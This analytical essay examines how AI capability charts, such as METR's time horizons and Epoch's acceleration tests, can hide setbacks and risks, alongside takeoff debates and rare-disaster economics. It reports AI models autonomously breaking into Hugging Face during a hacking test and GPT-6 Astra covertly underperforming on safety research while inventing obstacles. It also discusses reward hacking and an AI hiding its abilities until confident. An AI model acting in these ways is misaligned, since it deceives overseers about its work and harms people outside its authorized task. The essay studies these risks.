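A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could create income histories that grow 2% a year for 144 years, except for one 29% fall followed by a full recovery. The fall would start either 100 or 20 years before the end. On a logarithmic axis that just fits the data, the fall would take up 12% of the height in both cases. On a linear axis, it would take up 4% if it came early and 20% if it came late.

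Participants would see one version, describe the history in their own words and then estimate the largest fall. If people notice falls because of their height on the page, those who see logarithmic axes should do better with the early fall and worse with the late one. If logarithmic axes make people overlook falls in general, those participants should do worse with both. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% in the share of people who notice the fall, researchers would need nearly 400 people for each of the four versions. The total, about 1,600, is fewer than Romano and colleagues recruited.

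A second part would test forecasts. The researchers would simulate economies in which disasters start at random with a probability of 3.5% a year, the rate in Barro and Ursúa's count. One group would see an economy's history on a linear axis, a second would see it on a logarithmic axis, a third would see only a fitted line, and a fourth would be told only the average growth rate. All four groups would estimate the chance of at least one disaster in the next 25 years. The correct answer is 59%, so their estimates could be checked for accuracy, which ratings of worry can't be. Participants would also estimate the chance of an unusually good outcome, such as income doubling, to show whether a plot hides bad events more than good ones.

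Researchers could test whether people account for collapses that a chart leaves out. They could simulate 40 countries, remove those that collapsed and show participants the chart of one survivor. They would tell only half of the participants how many countries they had removed. If the other half gave much lower odds of collapse, that would show how much a survivor's chart can mislead people who don't know about the missing cases.

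The researchers should repeat the experiment with professional forecasters, and with the same curves labelled as AI capability instead of income. The strong claim would gain support if people shown logarithmic plots gave lower probabilities of disaster than the other groups and were further from the true figure of 59%. If their estimates were lower but closer to 59%, the logarithmic axis would be correcting the other groups' overestimate of the risk.

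## What AI capability curves leave out, and what has gone wrong alongside them

METR's plot of time horizons is probably the best-known curve in AI forecasting. It has a logarithmic axis, and its line has only ever risen. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the plot helped start a campaign to slow AI development, with supporters such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. A smooth exponential can evidently alarm people who think the plotted quantity is itself dangerous. But the plot still leaves out a lot of bad news, partly because of how METR builds it.

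### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure in March 2025. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to do each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools that let it act over many steps, then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the odds of success on a task that takes a human t minutes are:

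odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon has an 80% chance of success on half-hour tasks (odds of 4 to 1) and a 20% chance on eight-hour tasks (odds of 1 to 4). When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

METR's estimate of a seven-month doubling time dates from March 2025. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Over a year, that shorter doubling time means the horizon grows tenfold instead of a little more than threefold.

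The doubling time depends on the starting date and the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, the doubling time measured from 2019 stayed at 196 days, which METR rounds to 7 months. Measured from 2023, it fell from 165 days to 131, and from 2024 it was 89 days. Estimates for individual models changed more. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, mainly because the tasks were different.

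The longest horizons are the least certain. METR had 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. In January 2026, when the leading model's horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20. By March, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the January forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. But the 95% interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would mean almost no progress since January, and the high end would mean about two years' worth at the long-run rate. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

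### A record that can only rise

METR and the research institute Epoch AI have usually fitted their trend lines only to models that beat every earlier one, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). Such a line can flatten but can't fall, because each model it includes scored higher than the one before.

Frontier plots connect only record-setting models, and METR counted only 17 of the 33 models in its first set of estimates as state of the art. In that set, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 138 minutes in August 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of 122 minutes in September, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max set the next record of 173 minutes in November. A frontier plot connects GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and skips Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lower score was not a setback, since a different company made Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its confidence interval overlaps almost completely with GPT-5's,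 but the plot would skip a real setback too.

This is a sensible way to choose the data for someone who wants to know what the best AI can do, but it is much less useful for finding out what AI people can use. When METR revised its estimates, it couldn't retest some older models because they were no longer publicly available, but their records stayed on the chart. If every company withdrew its ten best models tomorrow, the line would not move, although users would have much weaker AI.

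Including only record-setting models also makes the line slightly too high when the measurements are noisy. Suppose five models have the same true horizon and each estimate has an independent error of about 30%. The highest estimate will typically be about 40% too high, and it may be the only one that sets a record. This raises the level of the line more than its slope if the noise and the number of models per record stay about the same over time.

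### A break inside a smooth curve

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had recently sped up. It used four measures of capability: its own index, which combines many benchmarks; the logarithm of METR's time horizon; an index of mathematics tests; and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, another was a line with at most one bend, and a third gave reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, a separate line from other models. The other five could only get steeper, and the most extreme reached infinity on a finite date.

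To compare the curves, Epoch fitted each one to the data up to a given date and measured its prediction error over the next six months. It then added one more observation and repeated the process. This is a harder test than fitting the whole history, since a curve with more parameters can fit the past well and still predict badly.

On three of the four measures, the pair of lines predicted performance best. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance (a level shift, in growth economics) and then improved two to three times as fast as other models had (a trend break). The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch suggested that WeirdML's rules, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools, may differ too much from the conditions in which companies had been training their models. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML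 data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

Progress may also have accelerated gradually rather than at a break, since several of the steadily steepening curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures. Companies changed several things within a few months, including how much computing power models used when answering questions, so the split between the two kinds of model is partly a matter of convenience. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch warned that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

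METR's revision shows how easily a long trend line hides a change like this. The trend since 2019 had the same doubling time on the old and new tasks and fit the new ones only slightly worse, although the trend since 2024 was more than twice as fast. A forecaster who looked only at the long trend would have missed an acceleration like the one Nordhaus found in computing. Someone who thinks powerful AI is dangerous would consider that acceleration bad news, even though no quantity on the chart fell.

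### What a 50% success rate leaves out

A 50% time horizon depends on how often an agent fails, but not on how much harm the failures do. An agent that gives up on a task and one that deletes the user's files both score zero. METR looks for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task, and reviewers can change the score of a run that cheated. This correction makes the horizon more accurate, but the cheating then looks like any other failure on the curve.

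The harm that agents do in a year is roughly the number of tasks people give them, times the chance of failure, times the average harm per failure. The time horizon is evidence only about the chance of failure. If the failure rate halves while use grows tenfold, there are five times as many failures. The average harm can also rise, because people tend to give more capable agents more access. Whether such harm would build up gradually or arrive suddenly is a separate debate.

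A 50% success rate is also a low standard for dangerous work. If β is 1, an agent with a 12-hour 50% horizon succeeds 80% of the time on three-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. It expects them to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons. Even if it is right, the 99% horizon in this example would be about a hundred times shorter than the 50% horizon.

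Failures also cluster on particular tasks. METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the time horizon it had then measured for the model. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its chance of success therefore depends on which of these tasks it is given, and on some of them running it again won't help.

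Researchers have also asked whether an agent becomes more likely to fail the longer it works. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord noticed that METR's data fit a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Later fits seemed to show the hazard falling as a task went on, which would be encouraging for anyone planning to leave an agent alone on a long task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that time-horizon curves can't support that conclusion.

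A made-up example shows why. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, and an agent's chance of success on them halves with each extra hour of task length. The other half are easy, and its chance of success on those halves only with every ten extra hours. Averaged over both kinds, success falls by 28% between very short tasks and one-hour tasks, but by only 7% between nine-hour and ten-hour tasks, because nearly all the successes on long tasks are on easy ones. The agent therefore seems to become more reliable as a task goes on, even though its hazard is constant within each kind of task.

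Repeated runs contain some of the missing information. Zhao's model describes the hazard within a task by a number k, which is below 1 if the hazard falls, 1 if it is constant and above 1 if it rises. If the chance of one success is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed is:

1 / (1 + 2^(β/k) × (t/h)^β)

If β is 0.8, three agents with k values of 0.8, 1 and 2 could have exactly the same horizon curve. But on tasks at their 50% horizon, two runs would both succeed 33%, 36% and 43% of the time respectively. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that found the horizon was about 2.3 times shorter when four runs all had to succeed. In this model, that corresponds to a k of about 1.6, so the hazard would be rising.

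That reading assumes the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption in four experiments with two openly available reasoning models, asking for a certain number of steps and then for twice as many. Each time, the models did worse on the same first steps when the task was longer. The longer lists in the instructions accounted for the largest part of the effect. The tasks were artificial, so the result may not carry over to real work, but it is a reason to doubt that long tasks are just short tasks run for longer. Forecasters who want to know how agents fail on long jobs need to record the agents' errors during the task.

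### Equal steps on an unequal scale

On a logarithmic axis, going from 3 minutes to 30 takes up the same height as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian examined whether the two steps represent the same amount of progress. They used METR's 228 tasks and results from 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult each task was for AI, and compared that with how long it took people. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, but they allowed the relationship to curve.

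They found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A system that could do the shorter ones could usually do the longer ones soon afterwards, so this stretch of the plot makes progress look larger than it was. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. On all twelve of their measures, their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than the standard method did, with the largest improvements for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

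This changes what some past jumps mean, but the trend remains. Nguyen and Fithian say they don't challenge the exponential growth. When they plotted their direct estimate of each system's ability, rescaled to METR's units, the series was almost identical to the horizon series.

The bigger problem is that we don't know how difficulty changes with task length beyond the present tasks, which go up to about 30 hours. If difficulty is flat again between a day and a month, horizons could shoot up after a modest improvement in ability. If it is unusually steep there, the trend line could stall while AI kept getting much better. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, thinks this problem applies to capability measures in general. A degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature, but nobody has a scale on which one more unit of AI capability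 always means the same improvement. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a bend in a capability curve comes from a change in AI or from the scale used to measure it.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In November 2026, the blogger ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis with allowance for errors in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no human completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026). But a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would change all the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

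### From test tasks to work inside companies

People have often read METR's plot as a forecast of what AI will do at work. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares it with figures that OpenAI and Google released about how their own staff use AI. METR hadn't measured all the relevant models, so Naam estimated their horizons from Epoch's capability index. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September, compared with about 12 minutes in OpenAI's data and 9 minutes in Google's.

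If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, it would only delay the trend. It equals about five doublings, so at 3.6 months each, real work would lag the benchmark by about a year and a half. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is growing. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than in the extrapolations. Four months is a short time in which to establish a trend, but if the slowdown continues, both the level and the slope of METR's line are poor guides to real work.

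Naam also responds to the objections that Epoch's index may be the wrong basis for the estimates, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some tasks may be impossible. The last objection could matter a great deal when the standard is 80% success. If no one can do 15% of the tasks that employees give an AI, the AI has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 20% are impossible, even a flawless AI only just reaches 80%, however short the tasks are.

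METR has long warned against reading its time horizons as a measure of AI's ability to do jobs. Its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while most work is messier and depends on other people. The people it timed knew little about each project beforehand, so an experienced employee would usually be faster. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. Naam's comparison is therefore best seen as measuring a gap that METR had already described.

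The November update tried to address some of this with tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 did come out "borderline above the bar" on test design, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

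Outsiders can't always check the evidence about the most important kind of work, AI research itself. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning behind them on trust.

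### What went wrong in 2026

AI systems also caused harm as the capability curves rose. The clearest case came in July, when Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, reported a security incident. The following week, OpenAI said that its own models had caused it during a test of their hacking abilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke in autonomously. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

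AI caused this harm directly, although people had decided to run the test. The break-in affected one company, which is tiny compared with a catastrophe. It matters more as evidence that a leading developer could lose control of its models during a safety test, and that an attack could happen without anyone wanting it. On a plot of hacking ability, an event like this would count as an improvement, because the harm was itself a successful hack.

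In the second case, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work than it could on some safety research without disclosing it (*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, November 2026). Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as capabilities research, but only about 10% when OpenAI presented it as safety research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap.

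The model's own behaviour caused this drop, but OpenAI didn't find out exactly why it happened. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success, and was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. OpenAI thought a model might reasonably refuse some of these tasks openly, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. The immediate damage was some poor research, but OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the problem, and companies increasingly depend on AI for safety research. If this happened on a large scale, safety work could fall behind while capability curves kept rising.

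GPT-5.6 Sol did well on this test but was also one of the two models involved in the July break-in. A developer who had tested only for hidden underperformance would have found nothing wrong with it. A good score on capability or on one safety test is weak evidence about the other ways a model can fail.

Employment in call centres has fallen more slowly. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October 2026 that the number of call centre workers worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, which followed more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, which suggests but doesn't prove that AI caused it. In the Philippines, however, the industry's association says its firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times.

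A 5.3% fall is about half the threshold that Barro and Ursúa set for an economic disaster, and their threshold applies to a whole country's income rather than to one occupation. If call centres employed one worker in a hundred, a fall of this size would remove about one job in 2,000 across the economy. The loss can still be serious for the workers affected. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who changed jobs moved to other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

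AI-related shares fell by the largest percentage. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% on 5 November 2026 and ended about 12% below its October record. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters found that investors were worried about how companies would finance AI, whether the spending would pay off, and whether the US midterm election results would slow data centre construction.

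This fall came partly from doubt about AI's profits, not from anything AI systems did, so it is closer to Jim Reid's deflating bubble than to a disaster caused by powerful AI. The 25% figure is larger than the average economic disaster in Barro and Ursúa's count, but the two aren't comparable because Barro and Ursúa measured output and consumption. Share prices reflect expected future profits, and they can drop by a quarter while the economy produces as much as before. The fall in prices is not yet an economic disaster, though the damage could become one if a long slump in investment followed.

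All four cases are far smaller than the wars and depressions in the long-run record, let alone extinction. They show that harm and setbacks can occur while AI capabilities rise. But they don't help much in estimating how likely a catastrophe is, because a small break-in may have different causes from a loss of control over AI everywhere.

### What incident and insurance records can show

With a full record of failures, a forecaster could estimate how often AI does harm and how bad the worst cases are. Public databases of AI incidents mostly collect news reports, so they record incidents but not how much AI is used. If recorded incidents rise by half in a year while use grows tenfold, recorded incidents per use have fallen by 85%. Total harm may still have risen, and the same numbers could come from a change in how often journalists cover AI, even if safety stayed the same.

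Even a perfect record would give limited reassurance about catastrophes. Suppose people use AI a trillion times and none of those uses causes one. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as three per trillion uses, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing none. At that rate, another trillion uses the next year would cause three catastrophes on average. The next year's uses would also differ from the last year's, since the models will be more capable and people will trust them with more.

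Reporting bias distorts the record of AI incidents. The July break-in became public because Hugging Face disclosed it and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause. If OpenAI had kept quiet, a database might have listed it as an ordinary attack or named the wrong culprit. GPT-6 Astra's underperformance was even harder to notice because the only trace it left was mediocre work. Companies also control much of the evidence, as Anthropic's redactions show. But news coverage favours dramatic stories about AI, and several reports of one event can be mistaken for several events. Missing cases and duplicates don't reliably cancel out, and they probably affect different kinds of harm.

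Insurance records have a better denominator, because an insurer knows how many policies it has sold and for how long. But they count policies rather than uses of AI, and a company may claim for an AI failure under a general cyber policy without the insurer recording AI as the cause. Policies also limit payouts. If a company insured for $10 million loses $500 million, the insurer pays at most $10 million, so the payout data understate the worst losses most.

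The worst loss so far is also a poor guide to how large the next one could be. If losses follow a power law like the one Barro and Jin fitted to economic disasters, the typical worst loss grows with the number of incidents. Ten times as many incidents would make it about 1.8 times as large if the exponent is 4, and ten times as large if the exponent is 1. A few years of claims, most of them small, are too little data to determine which exponent applies to AI.

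## Arguments and economic models of growth that ends in catastrophe

A few years of incident reports and insurance claims can't show how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, so forecasters rely mostly on arguments and models. Some expect AI to transform the economy for years before it could end civilisation, which would give everyone time to notice. Others expect ordinary growth right up until the catastrophe, in which case GDP data would give no warning.

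### Would GDP give a warning?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out the gradual view in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone, responded to it passage by passage in a chat log (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

Christiano assumes that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that produces almost as much economic growth and military power. Companies will build this inferior version because even it would be very profitable. He therefore expects the most powerful AI to arrive in a world that weaker AI has already transformed. As a test of this view, he predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

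The world economy would double in four years if it grew by 19% a year, but it would also double if it grew by 5%, 10%, 20% and 45% in successive years. It has grown by 5% before, so the first year would look like an ordinary boom, and growth wouldn't be clearly abnormal until the second.

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will come first but denies that it must have almost as much effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it almost worked but produced hardly any power. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery that humans have but far less than 10% of the impact on the planet. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, so usefulness could jump when humans happened to evolve. Companies do try to make AI useful, so its usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky thinks this reply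 explains away a counterexample but gives no positive reason to expect a smooth path.

He also explains why AI would not push GDP above its trend. He says researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the delay is bureaucracy, so an AI that designed one in an hour would add nothing to output. He thinks obstacles like this will keep GDP on its path until an AI can get around them, and that an AI able to do that could also kill everyone. He therefore expects world GDP "to stay on trend up until the world ends abruptly".

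The AI's own behavior could also fail to give warning. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would have good reason to do nothing suspicious, while one that was sure of hiding everything could act. Yudkowsky also describes, as one possibility among many, an AI that secretly improves its own design.

His examples show that a close precursor can have almost none of the effects of the finished technology, but they can't show that AI works this way. Christiano's argument seems stronger for economic output, where millions of buyers with different needs will pay for whatever works, than for a single decisive attack, which either succeeds or fails.

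Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree less than their slogans suggest. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. He also doesn't think gradual change would be safe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists him among the experts who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 50%.

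Both views predict nearly normal growth in the years before AI becomes very powerful, so the small productivity effects that Federal Reserve economists have found so far favour neither. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the kind of early warning Christiano expects. Yudkowsky also expects warnings but thinks people will mostly carry on as before, citing how slowly governments moved to build vaccine factories during COVID-19.

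A third possibility is that the technology improves steadily and the economy still changes abruptly. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. If the AI part starts at 0.05% of output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows 3%, total output grows by 3%, 7%, 43% and 285% in successive years. Output rises by only 59% over the first three years, so it doubles within a single year before it has completed a doubling over four years. The AI part grows at a constant rate throughout, so it would be a straight line on its own logarithmic plot.

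Alexander makes a similar point in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, saying that the face of Mount Everest is continuous, but nobody would want to ski down it. In the Tom Davidson model Alexander is discussing, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by value, to all of them in about three years.

### Sudden harm from steady progress

To see what the dispute over warnings depends on, suppose an attack on a power grid takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and an AI system's error rate on each step halves every year. The table compares an attacker who makes 100 attempts every year with one who waits until the odds of success reach 80% and then makes 100 attempts a year.

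| Year | Error rate per step | Chance an attack succeeds | Successes, trying every year | Successes, waiting for 80% odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 0.04% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 16% | 3% | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 8% | 19% | 19 | 0 |
| 3 | 4% | 44% | 44 | 0 |
| 4 | 2% | 67% | 67 | 0 |
| 5 | 1% | 82% | 82 | 82 |

The AI system is the same in both cases, and a plot of its error rate would be a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The impatient attacker causes harm that builds up over several years, while the patient one causes none for five years and then 82 blackouts in a single year. An AI that hides its abilities until it is confident, as Yudkowsky fears, would behave like the patient attacker.

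Early failures matter mainly because defenders can respond to them. If defenders doubled the number of steps every year after year 1, an attack's chance of success would stay at about 3 or 4%. But they would need to notice the first attacks and keep doubling the steps.

Even an impatient attacker causes sudden harm if one success is enough to end civilisation. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 4% in year 0 and 96% in year 1. Harm is therefore gradual only if attempts begin while the odds are still poor and a single success does limited damage.

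### How often technologies have jumped

The research group AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 historical trends, such as the size of ships and the power of explosives. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Ten events produced a jump of at least 100 years in a trend with reasonably solid data. They include the first nuclear weapons, but also a pyramid, a suspension bridge and a superconductor.

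Some of these jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, greatly improved the record for the fastest crossing because any plane with enough range was already much faster than a ship. If planes had gained that range earlier, while they were still slow, the record would have improved less abruptly.

Many of the others were jumps in one feature of a technology and added little to its overall value. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in 1918, fired shells 40 kilometres high, about six times the previous record for anything people had launched, but it was a military disappointment. AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system that people often cite as a leap in AI, is not on the list.

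AI Impacts looked for trends that might contain jumps, so its count of ten events in 38 trends doesn't show how often jumps happen. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to estimate the frequency separately and got 24%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5%. He argued that nuclear weapons came from entirely new physics and that AI has no obvious equivalent. He also argued that the field is 60 years old, so researchers may already have made the easy breakthroughs. Finally, he thought a jump just as AI reaches human level is less likely than a jump at some point.

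Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, objected to using such frequencies. He thought that someone who wanted to know in 1940 how destructive a nuclear bomb would be should have studied nuclear physics rather than the history of the steam engine. That is fair when the relevant theory exists, but nobody has one for intelligence, so a forecaster is left with frequencies somewhere between 5% and 24% and little reason to trust either end. The frequencies also count jumps in performance, which can be harmless, as when a bridge is built twice as long as any before it.

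### Weak links

Charles Jones, whose plot of American incomes appeared earlier, argues that AI's economic effects may come slowly even if its abilities improve quickly, because most production depends on many tasks that can't easily replace one another. The tasks AI does badly, which he calls weak links, hold back the gains from the tasks it does well.

In a simple version, normal output is 1 and each task has a share s of total costs. If one task becomes x times as productive and nothing else changes, output is:

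1 / (1 − s + s/x)

If a task accounts for 2% of costs, making it infinitely productive raises output by only 2%. If AI did half of all work at no cost, output would double. Spread over 20 years, that would add about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth, an extraordinary boom but far slower than output doubling every year.

The same formula predicts large losses when a task gets worse. If the productivity of that 2% task falls by 90%, output falls by 15%. If it falls by 99%, output falls by two-thirds. So weak links limit how much a country can gain from improving one task, but not how much it can lose when one fails. This fits Jones's view that weak links may hasten AI's dangers while slowing its benefits. In practice, the loss would shrink over time as people found substitutes. But an attacker could disable an electricity grid before AI had automated the whole economy.

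Weak links do protect against harms that require many difficult tasks. An AI that could design a weapon might still need people to build and deliver it. This protection lasts only as long as the AI fails at at least one of the tasks an attack requires, and an attack probably requires far fewer tasks than an economy does.

### Why 2% growth has to end

Holden Karnofsky, who has led much of the philanthropic funding of AI safety research, argues in *This Can't Go On* that today's economic growth can't continue indefinitely. He calculates that an economy growing 2% a year would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size in 8,200 years. The galaxy has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. By a similar calculation, energy use growing 2.3% a year would require the output of every star in the galaxy in 2,500 years.

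He sees three ways present growth could end. In stagnation, it slows and more or less stops. In an explosion, it speeds up until it reaches physical limits, which an economy that doubled every year would reach within about 250 years. In a collapse, a global catastrophe damages civilisation so badly that it never again grows as it does now, or, in the extreme case, causes extinction.

Karnofsky's chart of historical data from 1950 has one dotted line continuing into the future, while his chart of the same data from 5000 BC has several going in different directions. The longer history supports only some of these futures. Growth accelerates over that period, so extrapolating it gives an explosion, and Karnofsky concedes that collapse "isn't suggested by the charts". He included collapse because of what he knows about nuclear war, pandemics and AI.

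The argument proves that the trend will end, which is easy to mistake for evidence that it will end soon. If the end were equally likely to come in any of the next 8,200 years, the chance of it coming in the next 25 would be 0.3%. Any claim that collapse is likely this century needs evidence other than the arithmetic of growth.

### Rietz, Barro and the price of disaster

In 1988, the economist Thomas Rietz used a model of growth interrupted by disaster to explain why shares earn so much more than safe government bills. This gap, called the equity premium, has averaged about 7 percentage points a year in the countries that Barro and Ursua studied, or about 5 after adjusting for the extra risk from companies' borrowing. Ordinary ups and downs in the economy are far too mild to explain it. Rietz suggested that investors were worried about a rare crash that hadn't happened in the period the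 data covered.

Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott, who had drawn attention to the puzzle, replied that Rietz needed to produce evidence of such crashes. In 2006, Barro provided that evidence from the disasters of the twentieth century. He thought that Rietz's reasoning had been correct, and that other economists had dismissed it because they believed it needed disasters more frequent and more severe than real ones.

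In the version of the model that Barro developed, consumption C changes each year as follows:

log C(next year) = log C(this year) + g + u + v

Here g is normal growth and u is an ordinary fluctuation with standard deviation σ. The last term, v, is zero in most years. With probability p, a disaster destroys a share b of consumption, and v is log(1 − b). The loss is permanent, so later growth starts from the lower level.

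*Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs* (Barro, 2007) uses a disaster probability p of 1.7% a year and an average fall in output b of 29%, counting only falls of at least 15%. Those disasters reduce average growth from 2.5% a year to about 2%.

The equity premium in this model is:

γσ² + p × the mean of b[(1 − b)^(−γ) − 1]

The symbol γ stands for risk aversion, which measures how much more an extra dollar is worth to people when they are poor. Someone with a γ of 4 would refuse a coin toss that could cut their consumption by more than about 21%, however much they stood to win. The first term covers ordinary fluctuations. In the second, b is what shares lose in a disaster, and the bracket measures how much more a dollar is worth during the disaster than in normal times. Investors demand a higher return on shares because shares do badly when people most need the money.

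With γ = 4, σ = 2%, p = 1.7% and disasters that all destroy 40% of consumption, the first term is 4 × 0.0004, or 0.16 percentage points. In the second term, 0.6^(−4) is about 7.7, so the bracket is about 6.7. Multiplying by 0.4 and then by 0.017 gives 4.6 points. The total is about 4.7 points, which is close to the observed premium. Nearly all of it comes from disasters, which happen less than twice a century on average.

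The example uses 40% because Barro found that disasters of that size have about the same effect on the premium as the real mixture of large and small ones. Using the average disaster of 29% would give only 1.4 points instead of 4.6. Replacing a range of disasters with their average hides most of what investors fear, much as a fitted line hides the disasters themselves.

High returns on shares are therefore some evidence that investors see a danger missing from a smooth chart. The evidence is indirect, and there are other possible explanations, including the survivorship effects that van Binsbergen and colleagues measured. The simple model's share returns also vary far less than real ones, which have a standard deviation of about 32% a year. Economists have dealt with this by letting the probability of disaster change over time. Because about half of the fall in a typical disaster later reverses,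 Nakamura and colleagues got a substantially smaller premium than models with permanent losses do.

Barro also estimated that society would give up as much as 20% of GDP every year to eliminate all chance of disaster, compared with about 1.5% to eliminate ordinary fluctuations. The economist Robert Lucas had earlier estimated that eliminating fluctuations in consumption would bring almost no benefit, but Barro objected that Lucas's model couldn't explain the prices people actually pay to avoid risk. The 20% figure is probably too high if half of each loss is temporary, but even a fraction of it would be a very large sum to leave out of a forecast.

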